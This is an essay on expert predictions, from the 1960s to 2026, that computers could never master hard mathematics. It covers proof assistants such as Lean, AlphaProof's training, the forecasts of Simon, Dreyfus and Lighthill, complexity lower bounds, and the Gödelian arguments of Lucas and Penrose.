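# Expert predictions that computers could never master hard mathematics, from the 1960s to 2026, and how they fared

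## What does it mean to say that a computer can or cannot do hard mathematics?

Since the 1960s, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have predicted that computers would be unable to do certain kinds of mathematics. Some meant that no machine could ever do it, others only that nobody would manage it with the methods then foreseeable. Optimists also made predictions, often with dates. Many of these predictions concern open problems, which are precisely stated questions that nobody has yet answered with a proof or a counterexample (a single case that shows a general statement to be false).

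As of December 2026, AI systems prove new research-level theorems and have helped settle open problems including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Runge (2026) goes further in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, ranking AI systems above even the best human mathematicians at proving and validating results.

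### Proofs, and the other things mathematicians do

A proof is an argument that leads by logical steps from definitions and accepted starting points, called axioms, to a statement. Anyone who accepts the starting points must then accept the statement. The classic example (He, 2025, in *Mathematics*) is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. If the list of primes ended, we could multiply them all together to get a number N. N + 1 would be larger than every prime on the list, so it could not be prime, and some prime q on the list would have to divide it. But q also divides N, so it would have to divide the difference between the two numbers, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so the list of primes cannot end.

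The same example shows three different activities that people call "doing mathematics". Calculating means following a fixed recipe to a result, such as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031. Checking the proof means confirming that each of Euclid's steps follows from what came before. Finding the proof is different because somebody had to think of multiplying the primes together and adding 1, which nothing in the statement about primes suggests.

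A single counterexample is enough to disprove a general statement. For example, the product of the first few primes, plus 1, is not always prime, though Euclid's argument might lead a reader to think so. The first five results, 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, are prime, but the sixth is 30,031, which equals 59 × 509.

Before any of this, a mathematician has to choose a question. At 16, Carl Friedrich Gauss studied how many primes there are below a given number x and guessed that the count is close to x divided by its natural logarithm. Gauss had no proof, but his guess gave later mathematicians something worth proving. According to He, they could not prove it until complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, had been developed. Complex analysis is a theory, meaning a body of definitions and theorems that helps mathematicians answer whole families of questions, most of which its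 builders never had in mind.

A machine can be superhuman at one of these activities and useless at another. Calculators outdid people at arithmetic long before any program found an interesting proof. So the claim that "computers cannot do mathematics" has no definite meaning until the speaker says which activity they mean.

### What a proof assistant checks

Even good journals make mistakes when checking proofs. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, cite a 1994 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* on the Busemann–Petty problem, which asks whether a symmetric convex body with smaller central slices than another must also have the smaller volume. The paper's answer for four dimensions was no, but a 1999 paper proved that the answer is yes. In 2023, a 2004 paper in the same journal was withdrawn because of a counterexample from 2006.

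A formal proof is a proof in a fixed logical language, which lets a program check every step. The program that does the checking is a proof assistant, and the one most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which dates from 2013. The Lean reference manual contains what must be one of the shortest formal proofs there is:

```
example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The word `example` introduces a statement without a name. The statement itself stands between the colon and the sign `:=`, and the proof comes after. The instruction `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", makes Lean work out both sides and accept the equation if they come to the same thing. Change the 2 to a 3 and Lean reports an error. (He notes that *Principia Mathematica*, the monumental attempt of 1910 to derive mathematics from logic, got to this fact on page 362.)

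*Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, includes a slightly harder proof that gives a better idea of the labour involved. It shows that twice the sum 0 + 1 + … + n equals n(n + 1). On paper this takes two lines. The formula holds for n = 0. If it holds for n, then adding 2(n + 1) to both sides gives n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), which is the formula for the next number. The Lean version goes through the same two cases, but it has to define the sum first and cite by name rules that no human author would bother to mention, such as 2 + n = n + 2.

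Instructions like `rfl` are tactics, small programs that each move a proof forward a step. Together they build a complete record of the argument from axioms to conclusion, which a small piece of code called the kernel checks. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT, point out that this design suits AI because only the kernel needs to be trusted, and the proofs it checks can come from anywhere. A language model may make a thousand failed attempts before it finds a proof, and the kernel will reject them. But the software around the kernel has had faults. Trail of Bits, in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), used one, since repaired, to get Lean's check marks next to a bogus proof, though a command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed the trick.

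The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. This slip would do little harm, since no proof of the false statement could pass the kernel. The dangerous slips make a statement easier to prove than its author intended. For instance, a theorem with a condition that no number meets can have a valid proof even though it applies to no numbers.

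For advanced mathematics, it is much harder to check by reading that a formal statement means what it is intended to mean. When the company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the meaning of the final statement depended on around 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. The post also examines 290 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

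It is safest to use a statement that experts vetted before anyone had a proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) could do this because the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared and carefully curated library. In many such projects, language models now write most of the code, and people read the definitions and statements. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that mathematicians need roughly ten hours of classes to do this for formal versions of their own papers.

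### Three kinds of program

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs by applying fixed logical rules, with no training on examples. A common method is to start from the axioms and the denial of the statement, then derive consequences until the program reaches a contradiction, which proves the statement. The obstacle is combinatorial explosion, which means that the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. If ten moves are possible at every step, there are 100,000 chains of five steps and 10²⁰ chains of twenty. Ju and Dong call this the critical bottleneck for most early methods.

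Provers of this type remain useful for answering many questions that have short proofs. The Equational Theories Project of 2024 tested whether each of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as "x times y equals y times x", implies each of the others, which makes 22,028,942 questions. The project settled all of them with a combination of human proofs, automated provers and Lean, according to Runge's paper.

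Computers also do calculations inside human proofs. A person proves that the theorem reduces to a finite list of cases, and a program checks each one. For example, no square number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7. There are infinitely many squares, but the remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n, so there are only seven cases to check. The squares leave remainders 0, 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1, never 3. A person can check seven cases by hand, but with thousands or millions, a reader has to trust the program or write another one.

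A language model is a neural network that its developers train on large amounts of text, and often train further by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of a well-documented example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The network first learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned from some 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs, each pairing the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic that the human author used next. Because the team needed far more practice problems than people had formalized, a second language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions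 of each problem.

In the main loop, which came next, the system drew a statement with an instruction to prove or disprove it. The network took the current state of the proof as input, proposed several tactics, and estimated how much of the proof remained. Lean ran the tactics, and each one that worked produced a new state. A search program followed the most promising branches until a proof was complete or time ran out. Each tactic took one point off the score, so shorter proofs scored higher. The training program then used the results to adjust the network, making tactics that had led to proofs more likely and improving the estimates. The next round started with the improved network, which could solve problems that the previous version could not. The whole phase took the equivalent of 4,000 specialized chips running for 20 days. For each of the hardest problems, the team repeated the loop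 on variants of that problem.

Faulty translations did not undermine the training, because a mistranslated problem still gave the system something to prove or disprove. But if an announced theorem were mistranslated, the proof would not establish that theorem.

Training of this kind reduces how much a program has to search, although it does not eliminate the combinatorial explosion. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the final version of AlphaProof solved about 30 percent with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

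Other developers train their models differently. In *Leanabell-Prover* (2025), the model writes 32 complete proofs for each theorem and receives a reward or penalty for each, depending on whether Lean accepts it. General-purpose models often learn without any proof assistant. *Toward large reasoning models*, a survey, reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got its rewards from fixed rules. For mathematics, such a rule can be as simple as comparing the final answer with the known one. This check is easy to run and works for any problem with a numerical answer, but faulty reasoning can earn a reward if the final answer happens to be right.

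### Four kinds of prediction, and what would refute them

A claim in principle is a claim that no computer could ever do a task, whatever its speed or program. A single success refutes it, but failures do very little to support it, since a later machine might succeed where those of 1970 or 2020 failed. Only a mathematical proof of impossibility could establish it. Such claims tend to be weakest in how they describe the task. Someone who holds that no machine will ever find a truly creative proof can deny that any proof a machine finds is creative, and then nothing could refute the claim.

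A more modest claim, about practice, is that computers will not do the task with foreseeable methods or resources. It is also harder to judge, because much depends on its exact wording and the reasons given for it. Suppose a critic wrote in 1975 that combinatorial explosion would keep computers from proving deep theorems, and fifty years later a language model proved one on hardware that nobody in 1975 was planning. The critic's judgment may have been sound if it was about the search methods of the day, but it was wrong if it was about computers in general.

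A dated forecast can be scored because it gives a deadline, a probability or both. "A computer will settle a famous open problem by 2030" is wrong if no computer has done so by the end of that year, and the opposite forecast is wrong as soon as one does. One surprising outcome does not refute a forecast of 20 percent, so probabilities can be judged fairly only across many forecasts.

A claim about understanding is a claim that a machine's result, even if correct, lacks insight or explanation. Another correct proof cannot refute this, because people who make the claim have already granted correctness. Better evidence would be mathematicians taking an idea from a machine's proof and using it elsewhere. The Liquid Tensor Experiment comes close. A team spent about 18 months formalizing a theorem of the mathematician Peter Scholze in Lean. According to Ju and Dong, the work led to a simpler proof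 and gave Scholze a better grasp of the argument's structure. This is evidence that machine checking can lead to insight, but people did the formalizing, so it leaves open whether proofs that machines find can explain anything. He's paper describes the Birch Test, which a critic could adopt in advance as a criterion. To pass, an AI-guided discovery must come about without human intervention, mean something to a human expert, and matter to the field. In He's judgment, nothing had passed as of November 2025.

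A success can refute a prediction that computers will never do something, but no amount of elapsed time can confirm it. A tally of such predictions can therefore contain only wrong and unresolved ones, however good the sceptics' judgment was. If forecasts have dates, both sceptics and optimists can turn out to be right.

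## Were the first promises and warnings about machine proof borne out?

The first sceptics were replying to people who expected computers to achieve a great deal soon. Those expectations rested on a few early programs that could prove theorems in logic.

### The first theorem provers and the ten-year forecast

In 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting on "artificial intelligence", Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw devised the Logic Theorist. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) traces automated theorem proving back to this program. It proved 38 of the 52 theorems the team gave it from an early chapter of *Principia Mathematica*.

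These theorems belong to propositional logic, which deals with how words like "not", "or" and "implies" combine whole statements. One of them says that if P implies "not P", then P is false. The proof starts from the axiom that "A or A" implies A. Replacing A with "not P" gives "not P or not P" implies "not P". In *Principia*, "P implies Q" is shorthand for "not P or Q", so "not P or not P" can be written as "P implies not P", and the theorem follows.

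The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into its goal by substitution, as in the example. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "A implies the goal" and made A its new goal. It could also build "A implies C" out of "A implies B" and "B implies C". Since every goal could lead to many others, the program compared rough features of the formulas, such as the number of different letters, and skipped those that were too unlike the goal. Such rules of thumb, called heuristics, shorten a search but do not guarantee success.

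The logician Hao Wang showed that these theorems did not need heuristics. His program proved all 52 in less than five minutes, according to Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). In essence, the method assumes that a theorem is false and breaks it into simpler parts to find a contradiction. For example, suppose it were false that if P implies Q, then "not Q" implies "not P". Then "P implies Q" would be true and "not Q implies not P" would be false. The latter is false only when Q is false and P is true. But then "P implies Q" is false too, a contradiction, so the theorem holds. Each step removes one logical word, so the process must end. In 1960 Wang reported that similar programs had proved nearly 400 theorems of *Principia*, including some with "for all" and "there exists". He thought that machine proofs of difficult new theorems might follow in the not too remote future.

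The speed was impressive, but the task was small. A statement with four letters has only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of true and false, which a student could check by hand. Success on this task was little guide to how a program would do in parts of mathematics that have no such procedure.

In a November 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. The part of the passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) bases the forecast on the speed of research and on recent developments, such as a computer in Illinois that composed music. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate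 extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power needed.

Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program for school geometry, made an even bolder prediction in 1960. He wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later. His program's best-known result was a proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. The proof compares a triangle ABC, in which AB equals AC, with its mirror image ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof. Dreyfus found that historians attribute it to Pappus, around AD 300.

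By November 1967 no computer had found and proved an important new theorem. The nearest candidate was probably a lemma about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, produced by a program called SAM in the mid-1960s. The lemma was new but modest, and a person had guided the program. Gelernter's forecast had failed four years before Newell and Simon's. Newell and Simon were 29 years out if we count the Robbins problem, an open question in algebra that a theorem prover settled in 1996, and considerably more if that theorem was not important enough. According to an essay in Boston Review, the deadlines for all four goals "came and went". The chess goal was met in 1997, and progress on the others largely stalled until the 2010s.

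The forecast, then, badly misjudged the programs of 1957. But in the same talk Simon said that, "in a visible future", machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. This prediction has held up much better for proving theorems. If Runge is right that AI systems now prove results better than the best human mathematicians, machines have reached the ability Simon predicted in this field, though later than he expected.

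### What Dreyfus said about mathematics

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, two years before Simon's deadline. He found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had begun with dramatic success on easy tasks and then led to disappointment. Pattern recognition had not had even the early success. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

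Dreyfus attributed the failures to three human abilities that programs lacked. He called the first fringe consciousness, an awareness of things outside the focus of attention. He quoted a chess player who, while thinking aloud, noticed that one of his opponent's pieces was undefended and only then started calculating. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, so Dreyfus thought it impossible that the player had found the piece by searching the whole board.

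Essence/accident discrimination, the ability to tell what matters in a problem from what does not, bears more directly on mathematics. Newell and Simon had compared their next program, the General Problem Solver, with a person working on logic exercises. The person once considered two forms of a rule together, while the program took them one at a time. Later, the person realized that he should have applied a rule to only one side of an expression and went back to correct the mistake, a step that had no equivalent in the program. Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote a program that made a rough plan before working out the details. To make this possible, they sorted its twelve logical operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. In Dreyfus's view, people had therefore already done the part that needed insight.

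The remaining ability, ambiguity tolerance, means using an idea only as precisely as the situation demands. A chess player can work with the idea of "danger" without defining it for every position. A program needs a definition, and Dreyfus argued that a crude one would make it play badly and a thorough one would be circular, since whether one piece is in danger depends on whether others are.

Dreyfus said little about mathematics itself. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and put theorem proving in two of them. He grouped theorems in decidable parts of mathematics, where a mechanical procedure can settle every question, with noughts and crosses. He expected progress there and counted Wang's program as a success. Theorems in undecidable mathematics, where no such procedure exists, went with chess and go. That area covers most of what mathematicians study, including the ordinary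 arithmetic of whole numbers with addition and multiplication. He thought proofs there took both intuition and calculation, and he judged the area "amenable to only a small extent" to digital computers.

Dreyfus did not say that computers could not prove theorems, or even that they could not prove new ones. It is less clear whether he meant his claim to hold in principle or only in practice. He wrote that chess and undecidable mathematics are like the simpler formal systems in principle, but differ in practice because of exponential growth. Yet he thought the circularity in chess definitions would eventually make the limits "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He held that significant progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, for which the only prototype was the brain. In the meantime, he recommended that people and machines cooperate, with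 the person structuring a problem and the machine working out the details.

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus again restricts his argument to digital computers. In the preface, the Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger explains that Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like our own. Oettinger found it curious that, on Dreyfus's argument, digital computers are limited less by lacking a mind than by lacking a body. On this view, people cope with a whole situation first and break it into parts only if they have to, whereas a program has to start with the parts. But Dreyfus grants in his introduction that a digital computer can in principle reproduce "any process which can be formalized" as instructions for handling discrete elements.

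Dreyfus's account of the programs of 1965 was largely right. They had nothing like a mathematician's sense of where to look, and the forecast of an important theorem did not come true by its deadline. He was wrong about digital computers in general. Systems such as AlphaProof run on digital chips, and their networks pick out a few promising steps without first trying all the others, much as the chess player Dreyfus described did.

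Nobody wrote down rules for this judgment, which came from training by reward, and one could defend Dreyfus on that ground. He quotes, with approval, the mathematician Claude Shannon's remark about a future computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, which is a fair description of a neural network. But Dreyfus says that machines this flexible "could not be digital computers". I think the argument fails here, and his 1972 concession shows why. Every operation in a neural network is simple arithmetic, which can be formalized, even though no line of the program specifies what makes a lemma look promising.

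Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had made a related objection in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a reply that the website Daily Papert reproduces. He complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. The objection was sound, although nobody on Papert's side could produce such an algorithm in the 1960s.

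### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician from outside AI, for an independent view of the field. He spent two months on it. His survey appeared with four replies in the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). It caused a loss of confidence in AI in Britain, including at the funding body, that lasted almost a decade.

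Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments, with theorem proving among his examples. Much of the early optimism about theorem proving came from the completeness theorem for first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". This theorem guarantees that whatever follows from a set of axioms also has a proof from them. A program that goes through all possible proofs in order of length must therefore reach the right one eventually. But the search can take too long to be practical, and Lighthill reported that the people most involved now accepted that the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain from faster computers.

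If a proof has 40 steps and a program has ten choices at each, there are 10⁴⁰ possible paths. A computer that tried a billion paths per second would need 10³¹ seconds to try them all, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. A computer a thousand times faster could search just three steps deeper in the same time.

Now suppose some form of guidance leaves only one or two moves worth trying at each step, or effectively 1.5. The number of paths falls to 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million. Even at a thousand paths per second, the search takes about three hours. Faster hardware also helps far more, because a thousandfold gain in speed now allows 17 extra steps.

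The guidance has to be very good. With two effective choices at each step instead of 1.5, a 40-step search has about 10¹² paths, 100,000 times as many. The guidance must also avoid discarding the right move. If it keeps the right move 95 percent of the time at each step, the search will retain a particular 40-step proof only about 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 67 percent.

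Lighthill knew that heuristics could narrow a search, and said they were the only methods found to work. But he objected that they came from people. In chess programs, for example, the formula that scored each position drew on human players' experience, and the computer contributed mainly speed. He considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious versions of AI.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years, and that AI would be a dull subject if huge random searches were enough to produce intelligence. He saw scientific value in working out how to express and use heuristics, wherever they came from. He thought nobody could yet know whether heuristics would ever make very large problems manageable, and that Lighthill's doubts were almost "an act of faith". But he admitted that no solution was in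 sight for getting a program to create its own heuristics.

The other replies in the volume were mixed. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill and doubted that there were many general principles about heuristics to discover, though he mentioned one theorem as an example. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought that discovering a theorem took the same skill as reading an aunt's handwriting, the ability to integrate a wide range of knowledge "in a flash". Donald Michie, also of Edinburgh, objected that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers' work but had not asked for their views.

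One of those Americans, John McCarthy of Stanford, also says in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the field had recognized the explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. But he concedes that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also gives a plausible explanation for the failed forecasts. Every so often, a researcher invents a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, and believes it can solve any problem once it has the relevant knowledge. If that were true, the predicted dates might be reasonable.

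McCarthy says that any problem solver, human or machine, also needs to be able to divide a problem into parts that it can think about separately. In the example above, dividing the proof into four lemmas of ten steps each cuts the search to at most 4 × 10¹⁰ attempts, even without any guidance within each lemma, but a person or program still has to come up with the right lemmas.

Lighthill's judgment of the programs of his day has held up well, and his critics disputed it less than their tone suggests. His forecasts also did better than Dreyfus's, largely because he refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. He agreed with those who thought it unrealistic to expect general systems before 2000 that could learn and make effective use of a large body of knowledge, and none appeared by then. He also suggested that progress in mathematics would come from observing much more closely how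 mathematicians prove theorems. Training a network on human proofs comes close to this, though Lighthill presumably meant that people would do the observing.

The combinatorial explosion shows only that blind search will fail, so Sutherland was right that it left open what computers in general could do. After starting with human proofs, AlphaProof improved its own search heuristics through practice, so a programmer no longer had to supply them. Lighthill also expected success to come from specialized programs with detailed knowledge of one field. That was a good prediction for the next 25 years, but it does not describe the general-purpose language models that came later.

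### Limits that mathematicians could prove

In March 1956, Kurt Gödel, the logician known for his incompleteness theorem, wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about whether mathematics itself limits how well any method can search for proofs. A machine can always find out whether a statement has a formal proof of length n by trying every possibility. Gödel wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow with n if the machine uses the best possible method.

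If the number of steps grew in proportion to n², say, where n is the length of the proof, the consequences would be enormous. For proofs of length 1,000, the machine would need on the order of a million steps, whereas checking every possible proof would be physically impossible. Gödel wrote that mathematicians could then leave yes-or-no questions entirely to machines, apart from the choice of axioms. They would pick an n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. He thought growth this slow was quite possible. Computer scientists learned of the letter only in the 1980s, so it played no part in the arguments of Dreyfus and Lighthill.

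Stephen Cook (1971) independently came to a closely related question. A tautology is a statement of propositional logic that is true no matter which of its letters are true or false, like the theorems in Wang's test. With four letters there are 16 combinations of true and false to check, but with 100 there are about 10³⁰. Cook showed that a fast method for recognizing tautologies would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Gödel's question is one of these problems, since a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

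Cook presented this as evidence of difficulty and said that he had not proved a lower bound. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but the question, known as the P versus NP problem, is still open and is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Even a proof that no fast method exists would not stop computers from solving many problems of Cook's type. Programs today routinely settle industrial ones with many thousands of letters by exploiting their structure.

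A definite lower bound came three years later for Presburger arithmetic, a much more modest-looking part of mathematics that deals with whole numbers and addition but leaves out multiplication. It can express, for example, that every number is even or odd: for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found a procedure that decides whether any such statement is true. Martin Davis programmed it in 1954, two years before the Logic Theorist, on a machine with a memory of 1,024 words. Davis later said, with some irony, that the program's great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

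Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that no procedure can do this job efficiently. Any procedure that decides all statements needs at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive constant. If cn is 5, the bound is 2³², or about four billion steps. If the statement is twice as long, cn is 10 and the bound is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits.

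The same bound applies to the length of the shortest proofs, given any reasonable set of axioms. Some true statements therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, and better guidance cannot help with those. It could help in the search example, where the proof had only 40 steps and the difficulty was finding it.

In 1974 Michael Rabin presented an argument from computational complexity, *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence*, to a computing congress in Stockholm. No advance in hardware or training will change the Fischer–Rabin bound, which limits programs that must decide every statement. The bound is much less relevant to whether a computer can prove a particular theorem that a mathematician cares about.

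Meyer (1974), in *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets*, describes an objection of this sort to the related results on undecidability. The objection is that people are only ever interested in finitely many statements of arithmetic, so it should not matter that no procedure can settle all the infinitely many others. This cannot rest only on hard statements being too long to bother with, because Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer later proved that, for another logical theory, a circuit able to decide every statement of up to 610 symbols would need at least 10¹²⁵ components. Even if each component were the size of a proton, the circuit would not fit into the known universe.

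But these theorems apply to procedures that must decide every statement, so the lower bounds reflect the hardest statements of a given length. The proofs typically construct such statements by encoding very long computations in them, and mathematicians rarely have any reason to ask about those. The statements they do ask about tend to have structure, such as links to earlier theorems, and a prover can give up on one problem and try another. Despite the bound for Presburger arithmetic, procedures for deciding it became useful components of software that checks whether programs are correct, because many of the statements that arise there are easy.

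He makes a similar point about undecidable statements. There are infinitely many of them, but there are also infinitely many interesting statements that mathematicians can prove, and mathematicians spend most of their time on those. The bounds on proof length also give people no advantage over computers, because if the shortest proof of a statement has 10³⁰⁸ steps, no human mathematician will write it down either.

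## Does Gödel's theorem put some mathematics out of a computer's reach?

Bounds on the length of proofs apply equally to people and computers. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem Gödel published in 1931 limits only computers. He claimed that for any computer, there is a statement of arithmetic that the computer cannot prove but a person can see is true. This is the best-known claim about what machines can do in mathematics in principle.

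### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system is a language for writing formal proofs, together with axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. One example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for every consistent formal system F that can prove basic facts about addition and multiplication, there is a true statement about whole numbers that has no proof in F. The second theorem shows that F also cannot prove its own consistency. Presburger arithmetic has no multiplication, so the theorems do not apply to it, and it can prove every true statement in its language.

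To construct the unprovable statement, Gödel first turned formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has the code 1 and the symbol = has the code 2. The formula 0 = 0 then has the codes 1, 2, 1. We can combine these into a single number by using them as exponents of the first three primes: 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Every whole number greater than 1 splits into primes in only one way, so we can recover the formula from 90. A proof is a list of formulas, so we can number it by the same method. Checking whether proof number y proves formula number x is then a calculation, which F can express in arithmetic.

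The next step makes a sentence refer to itself. Some formulas have a blank for a number, such as "__ is even". Another is "If you fill the blank in formula number __ with that same number, the result has no proof in F." This formula has a number too, say 1,000 (the real number is far larger). Putting 1,000 in its blank gives "If you fill the blank in formula number 1,000 with that same number, the result has no proof in F." We made this sentence by filling the blank in formula number 1,000 with 1,000, so "the result" is the sentence itself. The sentence, usually called G, is therefore true if G has no proof in F, and false if it has one.

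Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have a number, and F could confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, G has no proof, and so G is true. (To show that F cannot disprove G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger condition than consistency. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

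Most of the later debate is about the condition "if F is consistent". The logician Solomon Feferman (1995), in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, explains that Peano arithmetic can prove that G is true exactly when F is consistent. The second theorem follows, because if F could prove its own consistency, it could also prove G, which it cannot do.

### Lucas's argument and Gödel's own conclusion

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, set out to show that no machine can be a complete model of a mind. His argument comes to this:

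1. A machine works by definite rules from definite starting assumptions, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine that models a mind must be able to do simple arithmetic, and it must be consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the machine's formal system has a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person can see that G is true.
5. So there is something that a person can do and this machine cannot.
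6. The same reasoning applies to any other machine, so minds are not machines.

Giving the machine G as a new axiom does not repair it, because the resulting system has a new sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas also considered a machine that keeps adding such sentences by a rule, but the rule is part of the machine, so the enlarged system again has a G. He compared this to the whole numbers, where there is always a larger number and so never a largest one. He described the argument as a game in which the mechanist, who believes that minds are machines, must move first by naming a machine.

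Lucas wanted to know whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He expected machines to outdo people in many ways, and he admitted that the question they could not answer was a niggling one, but he thought a single difference was enough to settle the matter.

Gödel made a more careful claim in a 1951 lecture, which Feferman quotes. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even in pure mathematics, or some diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. A diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2. A problem is absolutely unsolvable if no human proof could ever settle it. If a consistent machine could prove exactly the mathematics that the mind can, its G would be true but the mind could not prove it. Logicians can turn G into a question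 about whether a diophantine equation has solutions, so that question would be absolutely unsolvable.

Gödel himself leaned towards the first alternative. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the text of a 1990 talk, Lucas (2003) reports that Gödel rejected mechanism because people can keep thinking up stronger axioms for set theory. But Gödel did not say that his theorem ruled out the second alternative, and Lucas's argument works only if that alternative is ruled out. The logician George Boolos thought even Gödel's version had a gap, since it is not obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

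### What Penrose added

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose learned of Gödel's theorem from a lecture course at Cambridge in 1952–53. In a reply to nine reviewers, Penrose (1996) recalls that he had been disturbed by the thought that some truths might be beyond human reason. He was delighted that the theorem, as he understood it, showed that people can go beyond any fixed set of rules they have reason to trust. He made the case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to Hilary Putnam's review, *Shadows of the mind* (1995), Penrose promises in the second book "a very clear-cut argument" that conscious thinking has a non-computational ingredient.

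His first conclusion was weaker than Lucas's and easier to defend. Penrose argued that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. He was describing the methods of proof that mathematicians share, idealized to be free of mistakes, rather than any one person's brain. He also limited the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is one such statement. A program can check the even numbers in turn and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so the conjecture is true if the program runs forever.

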